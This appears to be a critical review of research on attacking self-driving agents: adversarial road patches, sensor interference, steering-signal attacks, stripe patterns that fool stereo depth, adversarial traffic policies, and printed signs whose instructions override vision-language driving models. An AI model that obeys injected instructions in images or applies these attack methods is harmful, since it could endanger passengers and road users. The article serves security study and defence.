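Piazzesi and colleagues gave themselves write access to the camera images by editing the code of Learning by Cheating, an agent that drives with a single front camera. For each of four attacks, they altered every image in 120 CARLA drives. Without an attack, the agent completed 96 of the 120. Under noise from repeated signed-gradient steps, it turned right immediately and crashed every time. It completed 20 and 62 drives under two other attacks, and 97 under one that rotated and shifted the image. The agent's conventional controller, which converts a planned path into steering,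 didn't prevent these failures. Write access can therefore be enough to defeat a complete agent, but these tests don't show what an attacker could do from outside the car.

### Patches on the road

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, put printed-style patches on a simulated road and let unmodified driving agents drive over them. They chose three agents that rely on cameras without LiDAR (TCP, NEAT and Rails) from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. Without a patch, all three drove both test routes with no infractions.

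The attacker has white-box access to the network that processes the camera images, but can't tamper with the agent's code, GPS readings or controller, and can't change the patch once it is in place. The patches don't have to look harmless, because the study assumes that nobody in the car is watching.

To design a patch, the researchers recorded what each agent's cameras captured at the chosen spot and searched for a pattern that would produce the output they wanted. NEAT's network outputs waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next. The patch is meant to stop the car by pulling all the waypoints towards its current position, or steer it by turning the path to one side.

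| Agent | Output of its network | Patch meant to stop the car | Patches meant to steer the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Waypoints and direct commands | Car stopped | Failed |
| NEAT | Waypoints | Car stopped | Failed |
| Rails | Direct commands | Car stopped | No result reported |

With the stopping patch on a straight road, none of the three agents completed its route. All three repetitions against TCP gave the same result. A patch of random noise had no effect on TCP, and neither did a patch designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting. TCP was therefore responding to the specific pattern, not just to an odd square on the road.

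The steering patches were meant to push the car into the opposing lane on the straight road and to make it miss a right turn. They fooled the networks. For example, TCP's network aimed left on the straight road, but the steering command that reached the wheels didn't match.

Wong and colleagues traced this to two components. TCP and NEAT both have a rule that compares the direction of the network's path with the direction of the next GPS point on the planned route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point. The agents also use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard feedback method that calculates each correction from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

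When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the steering patches worked and the car left its lane. With NEAT's rules off, the car still took the turn normally. They then bypassed the network and fed the agents a constant false direction. The car stayed in its lane with the rules on, but when they were off, the PID controller passed the false direction on and the car left the lane. A PID controller can apparently absorb a weak or brief error from a patch, but it can't detect that the path it follows is wrong. The GPS rule is the stronger safeguard because it uses information that the patch can't alter. Wong and colleagues calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town.

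Making the car stop was much easier because the same rule checks the direction of the path but not its length, so a car that stops for no reason doesn't trigger it. Rules like this can also cause driving errors when there is no attacker, as GPS-based rules did in earlier work that Wong and colleagues cite.

The study has important gaps. It reports no steering attack on Rails, the only one of the three agents that doesn't use GPS targets and so probably the easiest to steer off the road. The attacker also didn't take the rules into account. A patch that turned the path by slightly less than the rule's threshold might push a car sideways without triggering the rule, and Wong and colleagues suggest studying attackers who know about the agent's other components. They also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so its colours stayed nearly the same in all conditions, whereas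 a printed patch on a real road would look different at noon, at dusk and in the rain.

### Blur, ghost objects and electromagnetic interference

An attacker could also interfere with a camera from a distance. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested three attacks on two more advanced CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with LiDAR:

- Poltergeist uses sound waves to disturb the motion sensor in a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.
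- ESIA (electromagnetic signal injection attack) uses radio-frequency interference to put coloured strips across the picture.
- SNAL ("Steal Now, Attack Later") adds faint patterns that make a detector report objects that don't exist. It changes the image digitally, so it requires write access.

None of these attacks requires querying the victim system or knowing its parameters. The attacks changed only the camera images, leaving data from the LiDAR and other sensors accurate. Sahu and colleagues imitated the effects of sound and interference by editing the simulated images, so they tested what happens after a successful attack on the camera, not whether an attacker could carry one out on a moving car.

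Each agent drove a 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic with 20 camera frames a second. The attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, the last of which is about twice a second. The driving score $DS$ multiplies the percentage of the route completed, $R$, by a penalty $P$ that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction:

$$DS = R \times P$$

A collision with a pedestrian multiplies $P$ by 0.5, a collision with a vehicle by 0.6 and a red-light violation by 0.7. A car that finishes the route after hitting two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. The next table gives the scores under attack, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation bound for SNAL.

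| Attack | Transfuser, every frame | Transfuser, every 4th | Transfuser, every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Interfuser, every 4th | Interfuser, every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poltergeist | 0.1 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| SNAL, ε = 4 | 23 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| SNAL, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 22 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| ESIA, low | 13 | 13 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| ESIA, medium | 70 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
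| ESIA, high | 0.3 | 100 | 22 | 60 | 13 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route. Interfuser completed only 9% of the route and spent nearly half its driving outside its lane. Both agents failed despite having accurate LiDAR, so a second type of sensor doesn't guarantee protection if the network has learned to depend on the first.

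The other results are much harder to interpret. Severe interference in every fourth frame left Transfuser with a perfect score, while mild interference at the same interval cut its score to 13. Interfuser ran out of time in its drive without an attack, but finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked drives. Three of the attacked drives also scored higher than the unattacked one. Each figure appears to come from a single drive, judging by the infraction counts. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that small differences early in a drive can change the rest of it, so luck could explain many of these differences.

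Sahu and colleagues conclude that interference can destabilise driving even when it occurs only twice a second. Transfuser committed infractions in all six drives with such interference and none in its one drive without it. That suggests a real effect, but the study would need many clean drives on the same route to show how often Transfuser crashes without interference.

They attribute Interfuser's better results to its safety controller, which checks the planned action against a map of predicted objects. The same caution probably lowered its score in the clean drive, where it made unnecessary stops and ran out of time. A car can also score very low without crashing. Under severe continuous interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 with no recorded collision because it got stuck after about three metres.

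The paper also presents the detector it is named after. It compares the left, centre and right camera images, whose fields of view overlap, and then compares the current set with the previous one. An attack should make the images inconsistent between cameras, over time, or both. The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card.

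This perfect result is limited evidence because the test samples, though from a different route, contained the same three attacks that the detector had trained on, and the attackers didn't try to evade it. Zero false alarms in 1,780 samples is also compatible with a true rate of about one in 600, which would mean two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could switch to a backup controller or park safely after an alarm, but they leave this to future work, so the detector hasn't yet prevented a crash even in simulation.

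### What happens when someone pushes the steering

Wong and colleagues found that a controller can block a false steering command from the network. In related experiments, researchers bypass the sensors and add the error after the network has made its decision. Wu, Zhou and colleagues used this method in *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks* (2023) to compare a modular agent with an end-to-end one.

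Both agents drove on a simulated freeway at 16 m/s and had to overtake six cars travelling at 6 m/s. The modular agent was CARLA's autopilot, which plans a path from map data and follows it with PID controllers. The end-to-end agent had been trained by reinforcement learning to drive from images. Wu and colleagues trained an attacker to cause side collisions by nudging the steering while the car was beside another vehicle. The attacker couldn't control the throttle or the brakes, so the agent could still slow down.

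The modular agent followed its path more accurately than the end-to-end agent under small disturbances and withstood somewhat larger ones. On a scale where 1 is the steering system's mechanical limit, most attacks succeeded once the average disturbance exceeded about 0.6 for the modular agent and 0.5 for the end-to-end agent. Successful attacks took on average 1.14 seconds against the modular agent and 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end agent. Wu and colleagues compare these times with a best human reaction time of 1.25 seconds in complex traffic, so a safety driver probably could not have prevented the collision.

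The follow-up study, *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025), again found the modular agent more precise under small disturbances. Under large ones, though, the modular agent became highly vulnerable and the end-to-end agent coped better. The study also tested a third design, a learned policy that receives eight numbers, including the car's speed and its deviation from the planned path, instead of images. This policy stayed stable up to a threshold and then got sharply worse. Whether a modular design is safer therefore depends on the size of the disturbance.

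The disturbances in these studies can also grow large, because the steering remembers them. In the 2025 version, the steering command $a_t$ combines the agent's new adjustment $u_t$ and the attacker's disturbance $\delta_t$ with the previous command:

$$a_t = 0.1\,(u_t+\delta_t) + 0.9\,a_{t-1}$$

A single disturbance of 0.5 changes the steering by only 5% of its range. If the attacker repeats it for ten steps, or one second, and the agent doesn't react, the change grows to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 33% of the range. The agent has to recognise and counter the error within that second.

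Wu and colleagues use these results to design a combined system. A conventional controller drives normally, while a detector checks whether the car is moving as a simple physical model predicts. If it isn't, a second, learned controller helps correct the path. They report that the system reduced deviation from the path by up to 78% under attack.

The write-access objection still applies to these experiments, because the attacker needs access to the inside of the car. Wu and colleagues suggest that a dishonest mechanic could install a hidden device during maintenance. They call the attack black-box, but the attacker trains against an identical copy of the agent. The end-to-end agent received images in which the simulator had already labelled every object, so its results don't include ordinary perception errors.

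In both the steering and the patch experiments, the agents that resisted small steering errors had a reference from outside the camera network, either a path planned from a map or GPS points along the route. A feedback controller helps when it compares the car's position with such a reference, but if it uses a path from the camera network and an attack has made that path wrong, it will follow the path into the wrong lane.

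### Signs that a car obeys

Some newer driving agents use vision-language models, which can read. An attacker can therefore use a sign with an instruction on it, which is much simpler than a computed pattern. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied whether printed text can override such a model's judgement.

The main driving test used DriveLM, an agent that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about six camera images, ending with what the car should do. In a typical scene, the car is waiting while pedestrians cross, and the correct answer is to brake. The attacker adds a sign that tells the car to proceed or turn. To design the sign, a language model generates short candidate phrases, and an automatic search then tests combinations of phrases and colours to find one that works across many images.

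The search needs only the victim model's answers, not its parameters, although the attacker is assumed to know the instructions that the driving software gives the model. Burbano and colleagues tested the finished signs on two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL, with images that the search hadn't used. GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 82% of the time, compared with 2% without a sign. InternVL did so 51% of the time, but the signs accounted for an increase of only 18 percentage points, because it gave that answer 33% of the time without one. The results varied widely.

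Careful design helped but wasn't essential. Signs that told the car to proceed worked on GPT-4o 84% of the time with the full method and 66% with phrases from the same list in plain colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, so passers-by might not understand a sign that the car obeys.

The models' explanations show that the sign didn't stop them from detecting hazards. In one example, the agent still identified the pedestrians and other vehicles but decided to turn left because it treated the sign as a traffic instruction. This attack differs from a patch that hides an object, and better object detection wouldn't help, because the agent already detects the danger but gives the sign too much weight.

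Burbano and colleagues digitally added the signs to DriveLM's images, which were recorded on real roads. The test was open-loop, so the 82% success rate is the share of cases in which the model chose the wrong action, not a crash rate. The paper's only closed-loop simulation involves a drone choosing a roof to land on.

They also printed signs and tested them with a small robotic car in a building. A second robot blocked its way, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o's decision was to drive on in 88% of cases with a sign on the second robot, 93% with a sign beside the route and 4% with no sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 54%, 42% and 17%. The attack therefore still worked despite printing, camera distortion and poor lighting. These figures seem to count decisions on photographs from the robot's camera rather than collisions. The comparison also used no sign rather than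 a sign with harmless text, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of having a sign there.

The tests included no GPS rule or separate obstacle check that could have stopped the signs from working. An automatic braking system that ignores text would probably have stopped the small car before it reached the other robot. The models were also general-purpose systems from 2024 that weren't trained specifically for driving, so the success rates may not apply to newer models or to those that manufacturers have trained for the road. Burbano and colleagues point out that making a car ignore all text isn't a good solution, because it sometimes has to obey a road worker's handheld sign.

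### Stripes that change the distance

The best evidence from a full-size vehicle concerns depth. Many robots and some cars estimate distance with stereo cameras, two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this difference, the disparity, is larger for nearby objects. With $f$ for the focal length in pixels, $B$ for the distance between the cameras and $d$ for the disparity in pixels, the distance $Z$ to the object is

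$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

To find $d$, the software has to match each point in the left image with the same point in the right one. Repeated stripes make this ambiguous because they look alike. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels, $B$ is 0.3 metres and a car is 20 metres away. The correct disparity is 15 pixels. If the stripes repeat every five pixels and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it gets 20 or 10 pixels, which puts the car at 15 or 30 metres.

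According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers there and at two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving car's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They used simulations and a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site.

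This attack requires neither write access nor a pattern computed from a network's parameters. It may not require an attacker either, since a fence can have the same kind of stripes, so Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, describes it as a safety problem as well as a security problem. Her team developed a software change that helps conventional algorithms recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match, and modified the AI models separately. The university's announcement shows that the effect occurs on real equipment, but it gives no success rates, speeds or distances from which to judge how reliable the attack is. A car that also measures distance with LiDAR or radar would have a second reading to compare, although Transfuser's results under blur show that a system may not use an additional sensor well.

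### From the simulator to the road

Control over timing is one of the main things attackers lose outside the simulator. In *Less is More*, the attacker chose about three moments in a drive and calculated new noise for each. A printed patch or sign can't do this, because it affects the car whenever the cameras capture it and doesn't change when the car corrects itself. An attacker could switch sound or electromagnetic interference on and off, but would still need to know what the car was about to do. Sahu and colleagues used fixed intervals instead of trying to choose the moment. None of these experiments therefore shows that a roadside attacker could reach the collision rates found for well-timed noise.

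There is some evidence that marks on the road can affect a commercial system. Piazzesi and colleagues cite a 2019 article in *IEEE Spectrum* about three small stickers at an intersection that could make Tesla's Autopilot swerve into the wrong lane. This is more direct evidence about commercial systems than tests of research agents in CARLA can provide, but Autopilot has changed a great deal since 2019. Whether such an attack works may also depend on whether the software checks the lane markings against a map, as the results for TCP suggest.

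The causes of failure are more likely to carry over to real roads than the percentages measured in simulation. Repeated stripes confuse stereo matching because of geometry, which is the same in a simulator and on a street. A safeguard that checks only the car's direction will miss an unnecessary stop in either place. But a driving score from one route in CARLA depends on the traffic, the agent and sometimes chance.

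None of the studies of complete agents shows an attacker outside a full-size car making its driving software steer into a collision. The stopping patches worked in simulation, the signs worked on recorded images and a small robot, and the Florida test on a full-size vehicle produced a false distance that could cause braking. Wong and colleagues say they know of no deployed vehicle that uses the agents they attacked. Production cars may have safeguards that would block these attacks, or gaps that the research agents don't have, and only tests on the production software can show which.

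## How can another car cause a crash just by how it drives?

A driver can make the car behind crash by braking at a moment when that car responds badly. Researchers look for such moments by adding a second car to a simulator and training it to make the self-driving car fail. The term "adversarial policy", for a policy that learns to make another policy fail, comes from Gleave and colleagues' *Adversarial Policies* (2019).

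### Training against a frozen victim

If both cars kept learning, each would face an opponent whose behaviour was constantly changing. Researchers avoid this by training the victim policy first and then freezing it, meaning they stop updating its parameters. Sharif and Marijan (2021) point out in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* that freezing the victim policy turns a two-player game into a single-player decision problem.

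Suppose that in state $s$ the adversarial vehicle takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $b$. Let $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the next state is $s'$, and $\pi(b\mid s)$ the probability that the frozen victim chooses $b$. For any action by the adversarial vehicle, the next state then follows fixed probabilities:

$$P_{\text{adv}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

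The victim is now part of the environment, like the road surface, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversarial vehicle by trial and error, rewarding it when the victim fails. The algorithm doesn't have to calculate the sum, because running the simulation produces the next state. The attack is black-box because it doesn't need the victim's parameters or gradients. But training takes thousands of drives, many of which end in a crash, so in practice an attacker would need a simulator and a copy of the victim policy.

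The reward determines what kind of crash the adversarial vehicle learns to cause. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) gave the adversarial vehicle 1 point if only the victim crashed, 0.5 if both cars crashed and −1 if only the adversarial vehicle crashed. They wanted it to drive properly while making the victim fail. But a car that can always ram the victim earns 0.5 each time, so a subtler manoeuvre that either makes the victim crash alone or does nothing earns more on average only if it works more than half the time. They report that the victim earned less reward and crashed in many cases, but they give no collision rate and don't separate crashes involving only the victim from those involving both cars.

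An adversarial vehicle may be able to cause a crash without getting in the victim's way. In Sharif and Marijan's study, the victim cars drove using small camera images, and the adversarial vehicle learned behaviours such as steering off the road while crossing an intersection. Sharif and Marijan describe this odd behaviour as a kind of noise in the victims' camera images, although every image was accurate. A victim may fail even with plenty of room, because its training rarely covered such a scene.

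### A lead car that brakes at the wrong moment

An early experiment in a much simpler setting, *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020), tested two policies that follow another car along a straight highway. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Both controlled only the accelerator and brake and aimed for a headway of 2 seconds. Their inputs were the follower's speed, the speed difference between the cars and the headway. The reinforcement-learning policy also received the follower's acceleration and had a memory of earlier steps.

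The adversarial vehicle drove in front. Every 40 milliseconds, it received the same four numbers and set its acceleration. To keep its driving plausible, Kuutti and colleagues limited its acceleration to 2 m/s², its braking to 6 m/s², and its speed to a highway range. Each drive lasted five minutes or until a crash. The road's friction varied at random from drive to drive, and neither car could observe it.

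With $t_h$ for the headway in seconds, the adversarial vehicle's reward at each step was

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\,100\right)$$

The attacking car received a reward of 0.5 per step at the intended headway of 2 seconds and 2 per step at half a second, so it could learn from near misses long before it caused a crash.

Kuutti and colleagues tried four speed ranges against each policy, with five training runs of 2,500 drives for every combination. The total was 100,000 drives, or over 8,000 simulated hours.

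| Speed range of the lead car | Crashes per run, imitation | Crashes per run, reinforcement learning | Average drives until first crash, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 487 | 0 | 563 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644 | 2.0 | 579 |
| 12–30 m/s | 800 | 0 | 245 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315 | 1.2 | 1,031 |

The imitation policy crashed 11,227 times (22% of its drives) and the reinforcement-learning policy 16 times (0.03%), including drives in which the adversarial vehicle was still learning. The reinforcement-learning policy crashed only when the lead car could reach 35 m/s, faster than any lead car it had trained with.

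A conventional test in earlier work had suggested the opposite, that the imitation policy was the safer of the two. Both policies had followed a lead car for ten simulated hours while it carried out preset manoeuvres, including emergency ones, with randomly varied speeds and timing. Neither crashed. The imitation policy never got closer to the lead car than 24 metres or 1.7 seconds, while the reinforcement-learning policy came within 8 metres and 1.1 seconds.

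The adversarial vehicle exposed a flaw in the imitation policy, which accelerates whenever the headway exceeds 2 seconds, even if the lead car is braking and already much slower. In one training run, the lead car learned to alternate between high and low speeds until the follower was accelerating hard toward it, and then braked as hard as it could. In another, it slowed both cars down, sped away, waited for the follower to catch up and braked. The flaw came from the policy's ordinary training, and nobody had planted it.

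Suppose the follower is going 30 m/s and the lead car holds a steady 12 m/s. To avoid a collision, the follower has to lose 18 m/s before it has used up the gap $d$, which takes a constant deceleration of

$$\frac{(30-12)^2}{2d}=\frac{162}{d}$$

At a gap of 60 metres, braking at 2.7 m/s² is enough to avoid a crash. At 40 metres, the car must brake at 4.05 m/s². On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the most slippery in the study, it can brake at no more than 0.4 × 9.8 = 3.9 m/s², so the crash is by then inevitable. The headway at 60 metres is exactly 2 seconds, so a car following the flawed policy may still be accelerating at that point. At a closing speed of 18 m/s, it reaches the 40-metre gap just 1.1 seconds later. A careful driver would have eased off the accelerator well before the gap shrank to 60 metres.

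The two tests differ in length as well as method, which makes them harder to compare. In the original speed range of 17–30 m/s, the first crash took 563 drives on average, or up to about 47 simulated hours. A conventional test might also have found a crash in that time, but Kuutti and colleagues didn't run one that long. They also didn't try a lead car that drove at random within the same limits.

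Length can't explain the whole difference. A policy with no crashes in ten hours probably has a true rate below about 0.3 crashes an hour (95% confidence). In the original speed range, the adversarial vehicle made the imitation policy crash at least 2.3 times an hour, averaged over all of training. It had clearly learned to cause situations that the preset manoeuvres rarely produced.

The reversed ranking also covers only two policies, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally produces safer cars than imitation. A better adversary might cause more than the 16 crashes seen with the second policy, since each adversary had only 2,500 drives in which to learn.

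### When does a crash reveal a fault in the victim?

Kuutti and colleagues object that an earlier experiment by Behzadan and Munir put no limits on the adversarial vehicle, since any car can be made to crash if another driver tries hard enough. The adversarial vehicle learned to approach the victim from behind at high speed, which made the collision extremely hard to avoid. On a real road, the attacker would also have been to blame. Such an attack does real harm, but it exposes no flaw in the victim policy that a developer could fix.

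Limits on speed and acceleration rule out impossible movements, but a physically possible movement can still make a crash unavoidable. A harsh case tests whether Kuutti's limits allowed this. Both cars are travelling at 35 m/s with a headway of 2 seconds, or 70 metres. The lead car brakes at 6 m/s² until it reaches 12 m/s. The follower takes one second to react and can brake at only 3.9 m/s² because the road is slippery. The gap shrinks by about 46 metres, leaving 24. A follower that keeps its intended headway and brakes promptly can therefore avoid the crash, so the imitation policy's crashes count as evidence against it.

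Some benchmarks assign blame by how the cars collide. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses rules adapted from nuPlan, a benchmark for driving software. The tested car is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. It isn't at fault if it was standing still, and normally isn't if another car hits it from behind. It is at fault for a side impact only if it was changing lanes. If it was moving, it is at fault for any contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian.

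These rules are easy to apply automatically, but they can misjudge whether the victim could have avoided the crash. Suppose a car going 12 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead of a victim going 30 m/s. The victim would have to brake at 16 m/s², which is more than tyres can manage on an ordinary dry road. Under the rules, the victim is at fault because it hit a vehicle ahead, even though braking couldn't have prevented the crash. If a car drifts slowly into the victim's side, the victim is not at fault under the rules, even if it had several seconds to make room.

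An alternative is to ask what a good driver would have done. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, R157, uses a "careful and competent driver" as its standard. Several computer models specify how quickly such a driver reacts and how hard they brake. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts these models in the victim's place. If the victim crashes and the model driver wouldn't have, the crash counts as the victim's fault.

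Their system, CARS, also uses this standard to design the attack. At every step, it scores the threat posed by each surrounding car and chooses one as the adversarial vehicle. It switches to another car only if that car keeps the highest score for several frames, which happened in 12–16% of drives. A generative model trained on traffic proposes movements for the chosen car, and reinforcement learning then adjusts that model to cause crashes that a careful driver would have avoided.

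In scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, the main driver model would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes. A Japanese model of a careful driver would have avoided 79.7%, and a third model, based on formal safety distances, 97.1%. All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none would have avoided 2.2%. The results for the remaining 24% differed between models, so whether a crash counts as avoidable depends partly on which model the tester chooses.

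Xiao and colleagues applied the same check to crashes from three other attack methods. The best of these had about half the share of avoidable crashes that CARS had, though CARS had an advantage because it alone optimised for avoidability. STRIVE, one of the three, mostly produced crashes that none of the three driver models would have avoided. Even with that advantage, the comparison shows that a large share of the crashes in other studies may be weak evidence of how well the victim drives.

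The share of avoidable crashes fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. The main driver model responds by braking, which helps less when another car approaches from the side. A human might steer out of some of these crashes, so some that the model can't avoid may still be avoidable.

### Attacking a copy of the planner

Trial and error is very slow when the victim drives from realistic camera images, because every attempt requires new video. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* with two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Rendering one 5.4-second scene for six cameras took about 1.4 hours on a graphics card, and one attack would have needed about 60 such scenes.

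The researchers, from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, first examined why these planners crash in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that puts the car in realistic collision scenarios. In about 96% of each planner's crashes, its perception had detected the other vehicle, so the planners mostly failed by not responding properly. An attack could therefore target planning directly, without interfering with the cameras.

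Seyam and colleagues copied each planner's last part, which turns an internal description of the scene into a path, and froze it. They then trained a small network to produce that internal description from exact data on vehicle positions and lanes. The combination is a surrogate, a substitute for the planner that needs no video and through which gradients can pass. Because it contains the planner's own parameters, the attack is white-box. It works as follows:

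1. The attack starts from a recorded scene with one vehicle as the adversary. A simple model of car motion turns a series of accelerations and steering angles into that vehicle's path.
2. The surrogate predicts, at several moments, what path the victim would plan in response.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the accelerations and steering angles so that the two cars reach the same place at the same time. Other terms keep the adversarial vehicle on the road, away from other traffic and within realistic limits.
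4. The search repeats this for different approach angles and timings, so that it doesn't keep finding the same crash. It keeps the attack that gets closest to the victim.
5. A separate search looks for an escape route that clears the adversarial vehicle by at least 4 metres after a one-second delay. If there is none, the researchers discard the scene.

The last step removed 15% of the attacks. It is a useful check for avoidability, but a generous one, because the search is given the adversarial vehicle's whole path in advance. A driver would have to recognise the danger first and guess what the other car would do, so even a careful driver might crash in some scenes where a safe route exists.

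Seyam and colleagues rendered 50 of the remaining scenes for each planner. SparseDrive hit the adversarial vehicle in 32 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The video follows the escape route, so these counts appear to come from the planners' proposed paths, not from closed-loop drives. With only 50 scenes each, the difference doesn't show that one planner is more vulnerable than the other.

The types of attack differed more clearly. Those against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with hardly any head-on approaches. Those against SparseDrive were a broader mix of cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking ahead. When the researchers retrained the planners on these scenes, each improved most with the scenes designed against it. This suggests that the weaknesses are partly specific to each planner, and that an attacker who trains against a different planner from the one in the target car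 would do worse.

On ordinary recorded scenes, about 60–67% of the collisions the surrogate predicted were real collisions for the planner, compared with a base rate of around 1.5%. But it failed to predict 43–46% of the planner's actual collisions, so the search probably misses many attacks that would work. The search also doesn't cover attacks by several vehicles or dangers involving pedestrians and cyclists.

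### Steering a model of normal traffic

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, started from a diffusion model of how people normally drive. The model learns to turn random noise into realistic paths for all the vehicles in a scene through many small corrections. Their method, E², adds a push $u_t$ to each correction, in a direction that makes a collision with the victim more likely.

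A stronger push makes the traffic less normal. If $p_0$ is the distribution of normal traffic, $p_u$ the distribution with the push and $g(t)$ the amount of random noise in each step, the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \frac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{u_t}{g(t)}\right\|^2 dt\right]$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula means that an attacker can keep traffic realistic by keeping the total push small. In practice, E² approximates this trade-off with one push towards a crash and another towards legal, physically possible driving. The setting $\eta$ controls the strength of the push towards a crash.

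E² pushes only a few vehicles towards a crash. It picks those that repeatedly come close to colliding in a trial run, then uses a small language model to remove unsuitable ones, such as parked cars that aren't in the way. The selected vehicles can act in a chain, in which one car disturbs a second and only the last one meets the victim. The collision rate was 54% with this selection and 29% with the same number of vehicles chosen at random.

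In the main closed-loop test on nuScenes, E² caused collisions in 60.3% of drives, compared with 51.3% for STRIVE, the strongest earlier method. Its traffic also scored higher for realism and left the road less often. On nuPlan scenes, which E² hadn't trained on, its collision rate was 78.6%, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative tested.

The realism score compares statistics such as speed and acceleration with those of real traffic, so it is a weak measure of whether a crash was avoidable. When Guo and colleagues removed the push towards legal and possible driving, the collision rate rose from 51% to 88%, but the realism score fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. The score is therefore too insensitive to be the main evidence that the attacks are fair.

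The method treats the victim as a black box, and the researchers tried it on three of them at the same setting of $\eta$.

| Victim | Collision rate | Average relative speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based lane follower | 51.4% | 2.1 m/s |
| Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula | 51.4% | 2.2 m/s |
| BITS, partly learned | 25.7% | 19.7 m/s |

BITS crashed half as often but at about nine times the speed, so a ranking by collision rate alone would hide the more dangerous crashes. Two of the victims aren't learned policies, which limits what the results show about learned driving.

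It is also unclear who was to blame for the crashes. The rule-based victim had a rear impact in 28.6% of drives and a side impact in 42.9%, and some drives had both. If "rear" means that another car hit the victim from behind, the nuPlan rules would not normally blame the victim. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the crashes a careful driver would have avoided.

### Checking the rules and trying again

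*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) allows only one vehicle to hit the victim, to make generated crashes easier to interpret. A language model tuned on examples of collision types chooses this vehicle and the kind of crash to aim for. It can also choose up to two supporting vehicles, which restrict the victim's room to move without touching it. A separate program picks each vehicle's path from 32 candidates and checks paths against road boundaries, traffic signals and physical limits.

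If the victim escapes, the system records how and tries again, up to five times. For example, if the victim braked early, the next attempt delays the danger to leave less room for braking. If it steered away, the supporting vehicles block that side more tightly. The victim's policy doesn't change between attempts.

The tests ran scenes from recorded Waymo traffic in the MetaDrive simulator. The attacks caused a crash 92.6% of the time when the victim repeated its recorded path, but 39.0% of the time when it was driven by a learned policy that could react. An earlier method, CAT, shows a similar drop, from 91% to 30%, although Wang and colleagues took those figures from another paper. Tests on a car that can't react are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed against one that can.

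Retries helped against three controllers that could react, in 500 scenes each.

| Victim | Crashes without retries | Crashes with up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| Cruise controller | 44.6% | 51.8% |
| Expert controller | 39.0% | 53.0% |

Allowing only one vehicle to hit the victim had almost no effect on the attack's success. With the same number of vehicles but no language model, the system caused crashes in 93.0% of scenes with a replayed victim, but in 43.6% several vehicles collided. The full system had nearly the same crash rate and no such pile-ups.

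The checks on physical limits were less effective. Even with all of them switched on, 13% of the results exceeded the acceleration limit and 19.4% exceeded the sideways acceleration limit. Wang and colleagues describe the checks as hard conditions that every scene has to pass, which is difficult to reconcile with these figures.

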